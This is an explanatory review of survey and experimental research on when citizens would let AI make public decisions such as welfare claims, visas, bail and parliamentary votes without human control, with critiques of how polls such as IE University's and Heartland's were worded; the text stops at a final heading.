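# When citizens would trade human control of AI for outcomes they like

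## What it means to hand a decision to AI, and how willingness is measured

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast health-care needs, check paperwork and look for fraud in benefit claims. In most of these uses, an official still makes the decision or can at least undo it. Human control is the power of people to make, review, reverse or stop a decision in which an AI system plays a part. To cede a decision is to let the system decide, with little or no human power to change the result. Some people say they would do this, and since the mid-2010s academics and polling firms have tried to find out who they are, how much control they would give up and what they expect in return. Nearly all the evidence comes from survey questions about imagined cases, so the results depend a good deal on what exactly the researchers asked.

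### A welfare claim at three levels of delegation

A self-employed woman whose income varies from month to month applies for a welfare benefit and waits while officials check her documents by hand. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, described such a system to roughly one in five of the 1,198 people in their UK experiment. The others read about versions in which an AI processed the claims. In the all-human version, the wait was usually four to six weeks but stretched to months in a downturn, and different officials sometimes reached different decisions on similar files.

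An AI system can enter her case at three levels of delegation, which differ in how much authority the system has. At the lowest level it advises. It reads her bank statements and recommends refusal, and an official considers the recommendation and signs the letter. She can ask that official for reasons, point out that one good month does not make a good year, and appeal to another official. Everything she could contest before, she can still contest. (What she cannot easily see is how much weight the official gave to the recommendation.)

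At the middle level, the system decides, subject to human review. An applicant may be refused before anyone has read her file, so her chance to persuade a person comes afterwards. How good that chance is depends on whether she can demand a review or must hope an official picks out her case, and on whether the reviewer sees the whole file and has time to disagree.

At the highest level the system decides alone. The applicant can correct a wrong figure and apply again, but nobody at the agency can rule that the system weighed the right figures badly. She can still campaign or vote against the system's use. The EU's data protection law gives people a qualified right to avoid purely automated decisions, to get a human to intervene and to contest the outcome. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, contrast this with the EU's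 AI Act, which requires human oversight of certain recruitment systems. That requirement is a duty on the organisation and does not by itself give the applicant a right she can invoke.

The middle level can also turn into the highest without any change in the rules. In one version of the text that Wuttke and colleagues wrote, a human supervisor must still approve every benefit decision. But staff cuts have left officers with more AI decisions than they can read, so most go through without meaningful review, and the AI also handles the first appeal. Readers rated their agreement that they were losing control over government decisions on a seven-point scale. Those who read this version averaged 1.14 points higher than readers of the all-human version, who averaged 4.24. Readers who heard only about a fast and consistent AI averaged 0.23 points higher than the all-human group, a difference that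 could be due to chance. Reading about the AI's benefits raised trust in government by 0.67 points, but this gain disappeared in the version without meaningful review. Some of this reaction may be to the tone of the text, which called the AI "impersonal" and the outcome a "bureaucratic barrier".

Researchers do not all divide the scale in the same way, which makes their results hard to compare. In the hiring systems that Wang and colleagues described, the middle option was an AI that screens applicants before a human chooses among those who pass, so no human reviews the applicants it rejects. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, varied the share of a decision made by the computer from 25% to 100%, but it is unclear what respondents picture as 75% of a decision about a visa. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy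 and support for artificial intelligence in government*, varied the AI's political role, from routine office work to helping members of parliament to making decisions in place of politicians.

### Better results, or results one agrees with

A person who gives up control to AI may hope for better result quality or an agreeable outcome. Better result quality means a decision that is faster, cheaper, more accurate or fairer, whichever side it favours. An agreeable outcome is a decision that matches what the person already wanted or believed.

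Suppose two taxpayers tell a pollster that AI should decide welfare claims. The first thinks officials wrongly approve and wrongly reject too many claims. The second thinks officials are too lenient and expects AI to reject more claims. An audit then finds that the system is very accurate and also rather generous. The first taxpayer is pleased, but the second wants the officials back. A pollster who recorded only that both said yes could not have predicted this, and would have been wrong to report that the public trusts AI to be accurate.

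To tell the two motives apart, researchers have to vary the quality of the decisions and their direction separately, but they often vary both at once. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked people in the US and the UK in 2022 to choose between a public servant and a faster AI that made more mistakes, all of them false rejections. A false rejection is both an error and the outcome a claimant does not want. Benefit claimants were less favourable towards the AI than non-claimants, and telling people that they could seek redress did not change their trade-offs between speed and accuracy. Claimants may care more about accuracy, or they may care about whether the errors go against them, and the design does not separate the two. The study of job seekers by Wang and colleagues has the same limitation, because its error rate was the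 share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected.

Political theory has older terms for part of this problem. A way of governing is legitimate to the extent that the people under it regard it as proper and deserving of support, and scholars of the EU distinguish three grounds for that regard. Input legitimacy comes from people like the claimant having influence over the rules, throughput legitimacy from fair and open procedure, and output legitimacy from good results. Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, split output legitimacy into goal attainment (whether the decision will achieve its purpose) and decision favourability (whether people accept it, agree with it and feel satisfied by it), which is very nearly the distinction between better results and agreeable ones.

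Starke and Lünich ran their experiment in April 2019 with 572 members of a German volunteer panel, a well-educated group that does not represent the country. Everyone read about the EU's annual budget and saw the same pie chart of spending. Participants were randomly assigned to read that politicians had drawn up the budget, that an AI had done it alone, or that an AI had proposed it and politicians had passed it. They rated the AI acting alone below the politicians on having a say, on procedure and on both measures of results. The mixed arrangement matched the politicians on everything except having a say. Since the budget was identical in all three versions, participants rated its results lower because of who had produced it. When people are asked whether they like an outcome, their answers therefore partly reflect their view of the procedure.

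### Polls, vignettes and conjoints

An opinion poll puts the same question to everyone in a sample and reports the share who give each answer. It is well suited to measuring how common a view is if the sample resembles the public and the question covers only one issue, but neither condition can safely be assumed. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) examined the sampling methods of 112 studies of public opinion on AI. Only 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Another 43% recruited people online without trying to match the population.

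König criticizes a well-known question from a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which suggested that about half of Europeans would replace parliamentarians with AI. The pollsters asked about both reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI, so someone who only wanted a smaller parliament had good reason to say yes.

In a vignette experiment, respondents judge a short description whose details vary at random. Wuttke and colleagues described five versions of the welfare system, and a computer randomly chose which one each person read. The groups should therefore be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. But we can't tell how much each detail contributed, because the version with the hollow review also mentioned staff cuts, tiresome appeals and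 frustrated claimants.

A conjoint experiment separates the effects of such details. Respondents see two systems side by side in a table, each described by the same list of features, and choose one. A computer sets each feature at random, independently of the others. In December 2019, Horvath and colleagues had people in the UK compare five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas. Wang and colleagues gave 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs each. Researchers use these choices to estimate the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the chance that people choose a system when one feature changes and the others vary at random.

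In the following example, which uses invented numbers, respondents choose between pairs of welfare systems that differ only in whether a human reviews the AI's decision and how long the claimant waits.

| Welfare system (invented data) | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviews the decision; 1 week's wait | 100 | 72 |
| A human reviews the decision; 6 weeks' wait | 100 | 50 |
| No human review; 1 week's wait | 100 | 52 |
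| No human review; 6 weeks' wait | 100 | 26 |

Respondents chose systems with a human reviewer 122 times out of 200 (61%) and systems without one 78 times out of 200 (39%). The average effect of "a human reviews the decision" is the difference, 22 percentage points. Short and long waits are equally common in both groups, so speed cannot explain the difference. The 22 points are the average of a 20-point effect when the wait is short (72% against 52%) and a 24-point effect when it is long (50% against 26%). In a real study, researchers estimate the same quantity with a regression and account for each person making several choices.

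Wang and colleagues warn that an average effect mixes how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. An effect of 22 points therefore doesn't show that most people want a reviewer. Suppose, in another invented example, that 60 people in 100 decide by the wait and choose to skip the reviewer only when the waits are equal, while the other 40 insist on a reviewer every time. The average effect of a reviewer is then above zero, even though most people would prefer to do without one.

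The figure also varies widely from one study to another. Among the American job seekers, having a human decide after an AI suggestion added about 29 points compared with having an AI decide alone. In the British visa study, raising human involvement from none to 75% added 4 points, less than accuracy or cost did. The job seekers were evaluating systems that might one day assess them, whereas the British respondents were mostly thinking about other people's visas. The studies also differed in wording, country and year. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

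### What randomisation can show, and what it cannot

An authoritarian predisposition is a lasting tendency to value obedience, conformity and social order over individual autonomy. Researchers cannot assign it at random, as they can assign who reads about a human reviewer. If people who score high on it are also more willing to cede decisions to AI, that shows only a correlation. High scorers may differ from low scorers in age, schooling or experience with officials, and one of these differences could explain both the score and the willingness. The same limit applies to party, ideology and trust in politicians.

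In König's survey of 1,115 Germans, people who wanted experts to run politics at first seemed keener on AI that helps to prepare political decisions. That link disappeared once König accounted for how much they liked AI in general. Liking AI may go with both attitudes for some third reason, or faith in expertise may make people like AI, which then makes them accept it in politics. We can't tell which from a single survey. König says that any causal reading of the results rests on theory. The theory is that ideas about democracy form early and opinions about AI in government came later, so the ideas about democracy probably influence the opinions about AI. That is plausible, but the survey didn't measure it.

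Researchers often combine the two kinds of evidence by checking whether a randomised feature matters more to some people than to others. Horvath and colleagues found that people who preferred dealing with officials face to face or by phone chose visa systems 54% of the time when the systems had 75% human involvement, and 47% of the time when they had none. Human involvement made little difference to people who preferred using an app. The effect of the feature within each group is causal, but the difference between the groups is a correlation, because people who prefer apps also differ from others in other ways, such as being younger.

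### Saying and doing

All of this concerns what people say they would choose. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) is a rare check of such answers against behavior. In 2022, Hungarian respondents rated how likely they were to donate their social media data to imaginary research projects. Nine months later, the researchers invited the same people to take part in a real one. Of the 769 who were eligible, 62% consented and 21% donated their data. Stated willingness predicted donation only moderately (a correlation ratio of 0.28, where 1 would be perfect). Stated willingness was associated with people's attitudes, but actual donation was associated with their demographic traits, which makes it harder to identify who is willing.

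The gap may not be the same size for ceding a public decision, which doesn't take the effort that donating data does. Other validation studies have mixed results, and in some, survey experiments matched real behaviour well. But the reasons Kmetty and Stefkovics give for the gap also apply to AI. Imagined cases leave out most of the downsides and risks, and people like to give answers that make them look good. Horvath and colleagues add that their respondents saw every feature of the system in a table, which real visa applicants do not.

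Research on AI provides little evidence of how people's opinions relate to their behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of questions in public opinion surveys on AI were about beliefs and judgements, and 7% were about behaviour. They also caution that support for a use of AI does not directly show that a person intends to use it or will act politically on that opinion.

Behaviour can also mislead by overstating willingness. Job seekers in the study by Wang and colleagues rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at only 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still meant to apply. A welfare claimant has even less choice, since there is no other welfare office to try. If she needs the money, she will submit her claim through whatever system the agency runs, so submitting it is weak evidence that she was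 willing to give up the right to have a person look at it.

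## How many people would let AI decide

The share of Europeans who would let AI make public decisions varies widely between polls. In a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain, 51% liked the idea of giving AI some of the seats in their national parliament. In the university's 2024 poll, only 8% would let AI decide who gets parole with no human supervision. The questions are too different to show whether opinion changed between the two polls.

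### The figures that made headlines

For IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), researchers surveyed 2,576 adults in eight European countries in January 2019, using SurveyMonkey's online panel. They asked how people felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions" about the running of the country, and 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. National figures ran from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. (The eight national figures average 29%, and it is unclear how the researchers got from there to 25%.)

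The survey question did not specify that AI would replace politicians or anyone else. A respondent could say yes while picturing software that sets electricity tariffs, with a government still in office and able to switch it off. But the university announced the result under the title *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. The World Economic Forum, in *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, then reported that a quarter of people wanted AI to make policy "instead of politicians".

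Two years later, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked people how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour, compared with 40% in the US and 75% in China. The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

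The question has other problems besides König's objection that it combines two proposals. The algorithm would have access to the respondent's data "to maximise your interests". That is a promise of an outcome the respondent would like, and no parliament could keep it for everyone at once. The proposal also falls well short of handing decisions to AI, since the algorithm would hold only some of the seats and people would hold the rest. The university's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, mentioned none of this. A column in The Jakarta Post, *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026), was still quoting the 51% in July 2026, without mentioning that the figure was five years old and predated ChatGPT's release.

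The most drastic wording comes from the United States. The Heartland Institute, an advocacy body in Illinois that promotes free markets, worked with the polling firm Rasmussen to survey 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 between October 31 and November 2, 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported the results:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| AI controls most public policy decisions | 41% |
| AI determines the rights of individuals and families | 36% |
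| AI controls the world's largest militaries | 35% |

The margin of error was 3 percentage points. On policy decisions, support was 55% among conservatives, 45% among moderates and 28% among liberals.

The policy question starts with the words "If AI continues to improve" but doesn't specify how good the AI would be. A voter who thinks today's AI is unfit to govern can therefore say yes while imagining a later one that is fit. The question then asks whether voters would support a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" and hand it to an advanced AI system. Neither yes nor no fits a voter who would like AI to draft laws for lawmakers to vote on. She would have to overstate how much power she wants to hand over or hide that she wants AI involved at all, so the missing middle option could push the headline figure up or down.

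The question about militaries adds a reason to agree, which is that AI control is meant to reduce deaths in war, but it doesn't include any risks.

An advocacy group has reason to ask questions whose answers will help its case, though its funding does not make the numbers false. Donald Kendal, who directs Heartland's Socialism Research Center, took the result as a sign that young voters feel failed by the current system and are turning to anything that promises solutions. Other commentators in the same article said that at least six in ten respondents opposed handing these decisions to AI. Since 41% supported AI control of policy, that would leave almost nobody undecided, so the commentators may have counted everyone who did not say yes as an opponent.

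### When human supervision is one of the answers

Responses differ when people can choose how much authority the AI gets. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), 3,006 adults in ten European countries said whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of public decision. They could accept full automation, accept AI with some human supervision, or oppose the use of AI.

| Decision | Fully automatic | With some human supervision | Against |
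|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to opportunities | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimizing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

For every decision on the list, most people who accept AI also want a human supervisor. On welfare, 58.6% accept AI in some form, but only about a fifth of those, or 12% of all respondents, would do without supervision. In 2021 the university had asked Europeans whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide on their welfare payments, and 30% chose the AI. A journalist could therefore report that 12%, 30% or 59% of Europeans would let AI decide welfare claims, citing the same university each time. The wording of the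 2021 question also helped produce the 30%, since it began by telling people that AI is often more accurate than humans.

People who chose "some human supervision" may have meant different things, since the phrase covers both an official who reads every file and one who checks a few each month.

Steven Pickering, Martin Hansen and Yosuke Sunahara split the scale more finely. In November 2024 they surveyed 1,322 people in the UK through YouGov and 2,611 in Japan through the Rakuten Insight panel. They asked respondents to think about how AI would advance over the next few years and to rate several uses of it from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). They reported the results on civil servants' work in *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) and on politicians' work in *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025).

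| Use of AI | UK average | Japan average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Only one average, for routine tasks in Japan, is above the midpoint of 3. Nearly four in five Britons gave the lowest possible rating to AI or robots taking decisions for politicians. At most about 13% can have been in favour, because each answer of 4 or 5 is at least 3 points above the minimum, and a larger share would have raised the British average above 1.40. That is far below the 41% that Heartland reported among young Americans, even though both surveys invited people to think about better AI than they had. Mentioning future progress therefore can't be enough on its own to produce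 a high figure.

The level of delegation probably doesn't explain all of the drop from helping politicians to replacing them. The statement about helping includes a benefit, "better decisions", while the one about replacing includes no benefit and adds robots. A fairer comparison would include better decisions in both statements. The two statements about public administration are worded alike, but they differ in the difficulty of the task and don't specify whether an official could overrule the AI.

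Who supports the use of AI also depends on how much would be delegated to it. British graduates were more supportive than other people of AI that helps members of parliament but, after Pickering and colleagues controlled for general attitudes to AI, less supportive of AI that replaces members of parliament. A poll with a vague question about "AI in politics" might show no difference between graduates and everyone else, because the two tendencies would cancel out.

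Starke and Lünich compared average ratings in their experiment on the EU budget, so their results do not show what percentage of people would let AI decide. They had expected AI to beat politicians on results, and had cited IE University's 25% as a sign that demands to bring AI into politics would grow. Instead, their well-educated German sample rated the budget's chance of achieving its goals at 3.15 out of 5 when AI alone had drawn it up and 3.37 when politicians had. On having a say, participants rated the politicians at only 1.90 and AI about half a point lower. These modest gaps suggest that the public is sceptical of AI but not very impressed by the existing arrangement.

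In a check on the wording, participants who had just read that AI alone decided the budget still rated the role of politicians at 2.63 out of 5. Many apparently assumed that politicians were involved. If a description of about 250 words leaves that much doubt, people answering a one-line poll question are probably imagining very different arrangements.

### Instead of whom?

In the 2021 IE survey, 51% of respondents favoured AI in parliament, but only 30% favoured letting it decide their welfare payments and 25% their mortgage applications. This is odd if people mainly worry about how much power AI gets, since a seat in parliament affects far more people than one welfare claim. The difference may be partly due to the alternatives named in the questions. The welfare and mortgage questions compared AI with "a human", while the parliament question compared it with parliamentarians, whom many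 people dislike. But the welfare question also concerned the respondent's own money and made her choose between human and machine, while the parliament question described an AI that would look after her interests.

Robert Wyllie, a political scientist at Ashland University, told The Washington Times that the Heartland poll reflected dissatisfaction with human government more than optimism about technology. In 2019, IE's researchers had likewise said that mistrust of politicians probably explained their 25% figure.

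The British and Japanese data give this explanation little support. Pickering and colleagues measured trust in government on a seven-point scale. If people turned to AI because they had given up on politicians, those with the least trust should have been the most willing to replace them with AI. In the UK, trust had no clear relationship with support for replacing politicians. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to let AI take its decisions. However, trust in government is not the same as trust in politicians, and the US may differ from both countries.

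AI would probably look less attractive if a poll named experts as the alternative, because experts don't have politicians' bad reputation. A 2024 study by Haesevoets and colleagues, which Pickering and colleagues cite, found that people trusted AI nearly as much as human experts on efficiency and performance, so AI would still finish slightly behind if a poll made people choose. AI doesn't always come out ahead of politicians either, as the EU budget experiment shows.

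A pollster could measure the effect of the named alternative by asking everyone the same question and randomly varying whether it ends in "instead of politicians", "instead of experts" or "instead of officials". The IE surveys, the Heartland poll and the UK and Japan surveys did not do this, so we cannot tell from them how many percentage points the word "politicians" adds to support for AI.

### Who answers, and who drops out

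Heartland polled only American voters under 40, so its figures, including the 41%, are probably higher than a poll of all adults with the same wording would have found. In most of these surveys, younger people are more willing to hand decisions to AI. In 2024 IE University asked whether people would trust an app that knows their political opinions to vote for them. Overall 21% said yes, including 35% of those aged 18 to 24 and 9% of those aged 65 and over. Older people in the UK and Japan were also less willing to let AI make politicians' decisions.

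Small national samples make country rankings unreliable. In 2019 IE University aimed for 300 respondents per country and gave a margin of error of 3%, but a random sample of 300 has a margin of nearly 6 points. The gap between Spain (26%) and Germany (31%) in that survey could easily be due to chance. The 2024 edition also compares citizens with public servants, and reports that an "overwhelming" 96% of the public servants would let AI match job seekers to vacancies unsupervised. Only 47 public servants took part, all members of one professional network.

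The IE, YouGov and Rakuten samples came from online panels. Pickering and colleagues point out that people who answer surveys online may be more comfortable with digital technology than the rest of the public. If so, these surveys somewhat overstate support for AI, and weighting the sample by age and sex would not fully correct this.

Researchers also differ in how they treat people who have no opinion. For example, if 100 people answer a question about AI judges and 30 say yes, 45 say no and 25 don't know, a pollster who counts everyone reports 30% support. One who leaves out the undecided reports 40%, or 30 of the remaining 75. IE University left out "don't know" answers in its 2024 survey, so its percentages describe only the people who took a side. Pickering and colleagues dropped anyone who had not given a usable answer to every question in their analysis. In the study of parliaments,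 this cut the British sample by a quarter, from 1,322 to 990.

Many people may be undecided. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or did not know when asked about AI's merits. The question was about AI in general, not who should govern, but people with no settled view of AI's merits are unlikely to have a firm view on whether it should sit in parliament. If they have to choose in a poll, small changes in wording can change their answers.

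### Whether support is growing

The IE figures rose from 25% in 2019 to 51% in 2021, but the national results make it hard to believe that support really doubled. Support hardly changed in the UK (31% both times) or the Netherlands (43%, then 44%), while in Spain it went from 26% to 66%. It seems more likely that many Spaniards liked something in the new question, such as having fewer parliamentarians, than that they warmed to AI much faster than the British and the Dutch did.

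IE University writes new questions every year, so the low figures in later editions don't show that support collapsed. In 2024 only 5% of British respondents accepted fully automatic welfare decisions, and 7% would have let an app vote for them, but those questions have little in common with the earlier ones, which also differed from each other. The 2024 report names only one exception, a question on whether governments should limit automation by law to save jobs (69% said yes).

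IE University surveyed 3,010 adults in ten countries in October 2025 for its next edition, *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), which was still the newest on its website in March 2026. This edition has no question about replacing politicians with AI. The closest question is about the workplace, and 90% would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. That preference may not extend to government, because people may want things from a manager, such as sympathy, that they don't expect from a tax office.

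Heartland's poll and the surveys in the UK and Japan were each done only once, so they can't show a trend either. To find one, a pollster would have to ask similar samples the same question several years apart, even if its wording had come to look dated. Even then, more people might say yes either because they had become more willing to give up control or because they were picturing better technology, since the AI that people had in mind in January 2019 was much weaker than the AI they know now.

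## How people weigh human control against better results

Several research teams have asked people about AI systems that are better in one way and worse in another, and used the answers to estimate how much of one benefit, such as accuracy, people would give up for a unit of another, such as speed. A poll that asks only whether AI should decide welfare claims doesn't show how much better the AI would have to be before a doubter agreed. She might accept it if it cut the wait from eight weeks to two, then change her mind again on learning that it wrongly rejects more people.

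### A simple model of choice

The calculation starts from the idea that a person gives each option a score and picks the option with the higher one:

*score = (a × weeks saved) − (b × extra wrongful rejections per 100 claims) − (c × cost) + (d × human control) + chance*

The letters a to d are weights, and a larger weight means the person cares more about that feature. In the simplest case, human control is 1 if an official reviews the decision and 0 if nobody does. Chance covers whatever the researcher didn't measure, such as a misread table or a bad experience at a benefits office. Because of chance, people choose an option with a slightly better score only slightly more than half the time. Researchers estimate the weights from how often people choose each kind of option. Economists call this a random utility model.

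Suppose a claimant's weights are 2 for each week saved, 1 for each wrongful rejection avoided per 100 claims, and 6 for a human reviewer. She would accept up to two more wrongful rejections per 100 claims to save a week (2 ÷ 1). To have a human reviewer, she would accept up to six more (6 ÷ 1) or wait up to three more weeks (6 ÷ 2), so she would be equally happy with a reviewed decision in five weeks and an unreviewed one in two. These ratios would stay the same if all her weights doubled. Carelessness shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, so the ratios can be compared between groups even when one answers more carelessly than another.

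### What a shorter wait is worth

In a 2025 article, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan added a third experiment to their two earlier ones on welfare and gave exchange rates for all three. The first experiment, from February 2022, had 987 participants who resembled the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each considered 36 AI programs that were one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each program, participants marked a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Of the participants, 506 answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought people in the opposite position would.

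Among those who answered for themselves, speed had a weight of 0.19 and errors a weight of 0.40. The six speeds were one week apart and the six error levels were five percentage points apart, so a week mattered as much as about 2.4 points of errors (0.19 ÷ 0.40 × 5). At this rate, an AI that is three weeks faster could have a false rejection rate about 7 points higher without being less attractive.

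If 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit, an increase of 7.2 percentage points means 720 more wrongful refusals. But the wording on the cards was "5% more false rejections", which a participant could take to mean 5% more than the present number. If officials already refuse 30% of entitled people, a 7.2% increase in that number adds only about 216 refusals. Dong and colleagues read the answers as percentage points, and we can't tell how many participants did the same.

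The sum also treats the third week saved as worth exactly as much as the first, whatever the length of the original wait. The second experiment gives a reason to doubt this. In September 2022 Dong and colleagues asked people in the UK about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, with a starting wait of four weeks. There, a week was worth about 5 points of errors, twice as much as in the US. A week is an eighth of an eight-week wait but a quarter of a four-week wait, and once we allow for that, the two results almost coincide: participants in both countries accepted about 0.2% more false rejections for each 1% cut in the wait. So people may judge a saving against the wait they start from, in which case an agency with a longer backlog couldn't rely on the figure of 2.4. (The British experiment also used a narrower range of speeds, and people may spread their answers over whatever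 range they see, so the match could be partly an accident of design.)

These exchange rates compare AI programs only with each other, so they also don't show that people prefer any of them to a public servant. When the AI in the British experiment was as fast and as accurate as public servants, participants rated it 45.4 on average, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. An AI that is a week faster but five points less accurate is about as attractive, so the average participant would still lean towards the public servant.

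Dong and colleagues describe the American analysis as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance. They registered the British one and predicted, incorrectly, that participants would value five points of accuracy more than a week.

### Claimants and everyone else

Claimants were less favourable towards the AI than everyone else, by an average of 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the US and 5.7 in the UK. The third experiment, from December 2024, gives little support to the idea that claimants mind errors more because they would suffer them. Dong and colleagues had 800 Americans, half of them claimants, choose between two AI programs in 30 pairs, with a starting point of 40 working days and a 30% rate of false rejections. This time the cards also showed the resulting rate, so nobody had to guess what "10% more" meant.

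Claimants who answered for themselves gave errors about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and speed about 51% less. For each 1% cut in the wait, they accepted roughly 0.2% more false rejections, compared with 0.3% for non-claimants. It is odd that claimants care less about speed, since they are the ones waiting. They may have learned to plan around the wait, or may suspect that fast decisions are careless, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation. It also can't show why claimants prefer public servants, because both programs in every pair were AI.

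In the first two experiments, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points in the US and by 4.2 in the UK, where Dong and colleagues paid for accurate guesses. Only about a fifth of the representative American sample claimed benefits. A minister who used national opinion to set the balance between speed and errors would therefore mostly follow non-claimants, who misjudge what claimants want.

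### Visas and parking permits

Those experiments put human control and AI at opposite ends of a single scale. Horvath and colleagues instead made human involvement one feature among several, and asked British respondents to choose between systems for issuing parking permits as well as work visas. In one parking task, councils gave out permits by location and officials had little discretion, while in the other, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities and officials had a lot of discretion. The table shows how many percentage points each change in a feature added to or took from the chance that respondents chose a system.

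| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Algorithm makes 25% of the decision, not 100% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Human involvement comes last in every column, and the 1 point in the final column could easily be due to chance. For visas, 19 points of accuracy added 18 points of support, so the 4 points of support from human involvement were equivalent to roughly 4 points of accuracy. The right to appeal added two to three times as much support as human involvement for visas, and more than that for parking. An appeal is also a form of human control, so this result counts against the claim that the British care little about control.

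The parking results suggest why respondents valued the two kinds of control differently. An official with wide discretion over who deserves a permit can be kind but can also play favourites, and respondents saw little benefit in giving officials more than a quarter of the decision in that task. An appeal, by contrast, gives the applicant some power.

The wording probably also shrank the effect of human involvement. Even at the lowest level, where the computer made 100% of the decision, respondents read that "an administrator processes the application", so they may well have pictured a person at a desk in every version. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the lowest level was "AI decides alone". Having a human decide added 27 points of support among the American job seekers in that experiment, about as much as the 28.5 points added by cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The right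 to a human review of a rejection added nearly 16 points, and an independent check for bias added 7. Wang and colleagues caution that comparisons like these put effects on a common scale without giving exact exchange rates. Still, the difference between the two experiments, roughly 4 points of accuracy against roughly 20, is too large to be explained by rounding.

Telling British participants about redress made no clear difference in the welfare experiment, which seems inconsistent with the value of appeals here. A difference in design could explain this, because each participant in the welfare experiment had redress in all 20 cases or in none, and so never had to choose between a system with an appeal and one without.

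### Judges, bank managers and algorithms

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, studied graver decisions. Just over 9,000 Americans compared pairs of decision-makers that chose either which defendants to hold in jail before trial or which applicants got bank loans. Some respondents saw two humans, some saw two algorithms, and about a third saw one of each. Respondents also saw each decision-maker's record, which for bail was the rate of crime by defendants released by mistake and the shares of white and of minority defendants wrongly held in jail.

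When respondents chose between a human and an algorithm, the two had equally good records on average, but respondents chose the judge 7.6 percentage points more often than the algorithm and the bank manager 4.3 points more often. Bansak and Paulson estimate that an algorithm would need a crime rate 8 points lower than the judge's to be chosen as often. On average, then, good enough results could make up for the absence of a judge.

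The average respondent would still have leaned towards a human judge over an algorithm even if the judge wrongly detained one racial group 40 percentage points more often than the other, the largest gap possible in the experiment, and the algorithm treated both groups alike. Respondents gave little weight to the racial gap whoever was deciding. In the bail task, they valued closing a 20-point gap about as much as lowering both groups' rates of wrongful detention by 3 points. But when Bansak and Paulson asked them directly for their top priority, 26% named fairness and only 20% named avoiding wrongful detention. Respondents may have named fairness because it sounds good. The racial gap also had no row of its own in the experiment, so respondents had to subtract one figure from another to work it out and could easily have overlooked it.

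### Having the final say oneself

In all of these cases the human in control is somebody else, usually an official. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested control by the person whose money or evening is at stake. Participants in three experiments chose between a human expert and an algorithm, on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each of the two either decided for the participant or made a recommendation that the participant could refuse. Each also promised either good results or poor ones. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples, of 211, 210 and 210, add up to 631.)

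In the first experiment, UK adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. Raising the algorithm's expected return from 3% to 21% moved the average answer 2.4 points towards the algorithm. Giving participants the final say over the algorithm's decision moved it only 0.5 points. In the second experiment, participants invested a real £1, and having the final say made no detectable difference.

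In the third experiment, which was about finding a date, the order reversed, and having the final say mattered more than accuracy. Raising the accuracy of the algorithm's matches from 75% to 95% moved the average answer 1.3 points towards the algorithm, while letting participants make the final decision moved it 1.7 points. When only one of the two options let them decide, participants preferred it equally strongly whether it was the algorithm (5.6 on the scale) or the expert (2.2).

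Schaap and Bosse suggest that people agree on what a good investment is but not on what a good date is, and that a bad match affects how they see themselves. If that is right, people should be more willing to hand a decision to AI when success has an obvious measure, such as a correct tax bill, than when it depends on judgement, such as whether a prisoner has reformed. In the 2024 European poll, opposition to AI was stronger for parole than for tax returns, which fits this pattern, although the two decisions also differ in how much harm a mistake can do.

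### Whether people who choose accuracy value control

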